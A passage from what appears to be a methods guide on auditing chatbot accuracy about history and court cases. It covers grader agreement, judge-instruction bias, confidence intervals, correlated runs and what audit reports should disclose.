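Agreement shows that graders apply the same standard, but the standard may be wrong. In HistoricalMisinfo, the students and the model judges worked from the same factual and revisionist accounts, which no professional historian helped write. The agreement score of 0.72 therefore shows that the judges read those accounts much as the students did. If an account is wrong, both groups will mark correct answers as errors and may still agree closely.

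Ulloa and colleagues' list of expected answers appears to be mistaken about the Khmer Rouge's genocide against the Vietnamese. If so, every grader who followed the list would mark the correct answer wrong.

Instructions to a model judge can also bias its grades. Ortu and colleagues told their model judges to penalise only understated death tolls, and not to fail an answer for exceeding the reference account's figure if the higher figure reflected the event's severity. This suits a search for denial, because deniers usually minimise, but it does not suit questions of accountability, where an inflated figure is unfair to the accused. The ICJ accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 Rohingya deaths. Under these instructions, an answer that invented a toll of 40,000 could pass while one that gave 4,000 would fail, although both are wrong.

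To look for shared mistakes, a tester can ask an expert to prepare answers with known errors, such as a claim that the vote in the Myanmar case was unanimous or that Min Aung Hlaing was convicted, and mix them in with the real ones. The report can then state how many of these errors each grader caught. The set should also include correct answers that look suspicious, because a grader who fails every answer will catch every error.

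Human markers should also work without seeing the model judge's marks. While developing their judge, Abboud and colleagues showed 20 annotators an earlier version's scores and asked whether they agreed. The annotators accepted 80.6 per cent of the scores. The final judge reached a weighted kappa of 0.74 on a held-out set of these approved or corrected scores, but only 0.33 on the corrected ones. The corrected cases were probably harder, but people also tend to accept a plausible mark when they see it first. Abboud and colleagues recognised this and relied on the blind test to validate the judge.

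### A 15-country study with expert graders

Dragomir and colleagues, from the Media and Journalism Research Center, tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025. They chose two sensitive topics in each of 15 countries, including Argentina's military dictatorship, West Papua in Indonesia and elections in Egypt. One group of experts wrote a short reference text on each topic, and a different group scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 on four scales.

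| Scale | What it measures | Highest country average | Lowest country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Descriptive, non-partisan language | UK, 4.69 | Argentina and Indonesia, 3.75 |
| Factuality | Accurate facts, dates, people and causes | Brazil and Egypt, 4.38 | Mexico, Romania and Colombia, 3.75–3.81 |
| Balance | Fair coverage of the relevant sides | Brazil, 4.12 | Peru, 3.38 |
| Tone | Style suited to professional use | UK, 4.56 | Argentina and Indonesia, 4.00 |

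Overall, the UK, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt averaged above 4.10, while Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico were at or just below 3.88. Among the chatbots, Grok had the highest average (4.59) and Meta AI the lowest reported (3.63). Answers about historical memory and corruption averaged 3.98, slightly below the 4.13 for social policy, and their main weakness was balance. Dragomir and colleagues link the differences between countries to how much well-documented material is available on each one, especially in English.

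Differences in how strictly the experts marked could also explain some of the gap. They had regional or thematic expertise, so different people probably marked different countries, and a strict marker for Mexico would lower its average just as poor answers would. Having several experts mark the same set of answers would have helped to separate strict marking from poor answers. The study names a lead author and 17 researchers, but its online report doesn't give the number of markers or their level of agreement.

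Each country average may also rest on only 16 marks. Every published country average on the four scales is a multiple of one-sixteenth, after rounding, as it would be if eight chatbots each received one whole-number mark on each of two topics. If so, lowering a single mark by two points would reduce a country's average by 0.125, nearly as much as the gap between social policy and historical memory.

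The overall score is the mean of the four scales, so good style can hide a serious error. An answer marked 5 for neutrality, 5 for tone, 4 for balance and 2 for factuality averages 4.0, which looks good. The pass-or-fail rule for the claims that answer the question prevents this.

### What 30 questions can show

Suppose a checker asks a chatbot 30 questions about court findings and 23 answers are right, or 77 per cent. Another 30 questions of the same kind would probably give a different score. A 95 per cent interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such samples. Wilson's formula works well for small samples. With p for the share right, n for the number of questions and z = 1.96, the interval is

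[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 23 correct answers out of 30, the range is 0.736 ± 0.146, or roughly 59 to 88 per cent. The chatbot might get anywhere from one question in eight to four in ten wrong. Larger samples narrow the range slowly.

| Questions | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77% | 59–88% |
| 100 | 77% | 68–84% |
| 300 | 77% | 72–81% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 74–79% |

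Most small audits therefore can't rank chatbots. If a second chatbot gets 27 of the 30 right, its interval runs from 74 to 97 per cent, which overlaps widely with the first. When both answer the same questions, a better comparison uses only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Say the second chatbot was right on six of these and the first on two. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen by chance about 29 per cent of the time. Even a split of four to none would happen 12.5 per cent of the time. A split of six to none would happen only about 3 per cent of the time, so it is reasonably strong evidence of a difference.

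The interval accounts for chance in which questions were asked, but not for marking errors. If a chatbot is right 77 per cent of the time and the judge mismarks one in ten right answers and one in ten wrong ones, the score will settle near 72 per cent. Adding more questions will only narrow the interval around that wrong figure.

### Repeated runs and related questions

Ten runs of 30 questions aren't equivalent to 300 separate questions, because a chatbot that has learned the wrong vote in the Myanmar case will probably repeat the mistake in most of the runs.

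A standard formula estimates how many independent answers the sample is worth. With k questions, m runs of each and a correlation r between runs of the same question, it is

km / [1 + (m − 1)r]

If r is 0.8, 300 answers give about as much information as 37 independent ones, not many more than the original 30. The repeats still show how stable each answer is. The simplest approach is to calculate the share of correct runs for each question, then the interval from those 30 shares.

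Answers to different questions can also be wrong for the same reason. A model may get five questions about one judgment wrong because the search missed that judgment. In HistoricalMisinfo, Iran had the highest error rate of any country, at 52.7 per cent. All 55 answers behind that figure concern a single event, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how models handle Iranian history in general.

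The remedy is to treat related questions as a group. Abboud and colleagues estimated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios rather than individual pairs. For Qwen3.5-122B's 2.11-point gap between contested and control pairs, the interval was 1.53 to 2.68. When they resampled pairs of countries instead, it widened to 1.14 to 3.08. The gap was still clearly above zero, but its size was less certain. An audit of court cases should likewise group its questions by case, and one question about each of 30 cases will provide more information than 30 questions about one case.

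### What to publish with the score

A report must state the model version, the date, the language, the search setting, the prompts, the reference answers with their sources, who or what graded the answers, and who paid for the test. Without all of these, readers can't tell whether the result applies to the chatbot they use, and nobody can repeat the test properly. The report should also give the number of runs and the interval around each score.

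Publishing the models' answers lets readers check the marking. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT) released the scoring dimensions, prompts and all model responses with *AI on the Frontline*, its test of advice about conflicts. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit of answers about elections, has separate sections on how the team established the correct answers, coded the responses and judged the study's limitations.

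A report needs to describe its grading criteria in as much detail as its grader, so that readers can tell what a failure rate covers. Forum AI's 90 per cent failure rate for election answers counted bias and poor sources as well as factual errors. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36 per cent of the answers contained a factual error.

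It is easy to leave funding out of a report. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Integrity and Verification Note* (2026) for the 15-country study states that the Center takes no money from the AI developers it tested. A second version, the Center's *Verification & Integrity Note* (2026), omits that statement. Both give a hash, a code calculated from the report file that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash lets readers confirm that they have the published version, but it doesn't replace a statement about funding. Graders may also have a stake in the result even if nobody pays them to reach a conclusion. The broadcasters in the EBU study, for instance, compete with chatbots for news audiences.

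An invented audit could report its result like this:

> On 7–9 December 2026 we asked Chatbot A, version 4.2, 120 questions in English, each about a different international court case. We used its website in Belgrade with search on and asked each question five times in new chats. We counted a question as right if at least four of the five answers were right. The score was 91 of 120, or 76 per cent (95 per cent interval: 67 to 83). An international lawyer wrote the reference answers, and a named model judge marked all 600 answers. Two law graduates marked a random 150 without seeing the model's marks. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78 and with the model at 0.70 and 0.72. The prompts, answers, marking instructions and reference answers, with paragraph numbers for each judgment, are online. A university paid for the work, and none of us has a financial interest in an AI company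 or has worked for a party to any of the cases.
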